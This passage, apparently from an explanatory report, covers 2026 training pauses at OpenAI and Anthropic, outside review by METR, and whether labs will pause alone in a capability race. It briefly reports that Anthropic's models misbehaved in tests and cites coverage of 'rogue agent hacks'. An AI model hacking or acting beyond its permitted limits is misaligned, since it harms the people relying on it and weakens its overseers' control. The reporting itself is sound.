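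Outsiders could not observe either pause directly. Shepp News, an Australian outlet, reported that OpenAI did not answer when reporters asked when the August pause had begun. Condon put the start in July. Condon reported that OpenAI had decided on the September pause within hours of a disclosure on the 25th, but the company later gave the 20th as the starting date. Some Chinese readers quoted by 刘 suspected that a laboratory might cite safety to explain away a disappointing training run. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but outsiders could not easily have ruled it out.

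In mid-August, Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused too. After its own models misbehaved in tests, it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Both companies asked METR to review the incidents, which gave outsiders some role, but only after the incidents had happened.

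Both companies stopped without any agreement that the other would too, which seems to contradict the claim that nobody will pause alone. But the stakes were small. At METR's doubling time, a rival that kept working for two weeks would increase the length of tasks its models could do by about 9 percent. Over six months, that length would more than triple.
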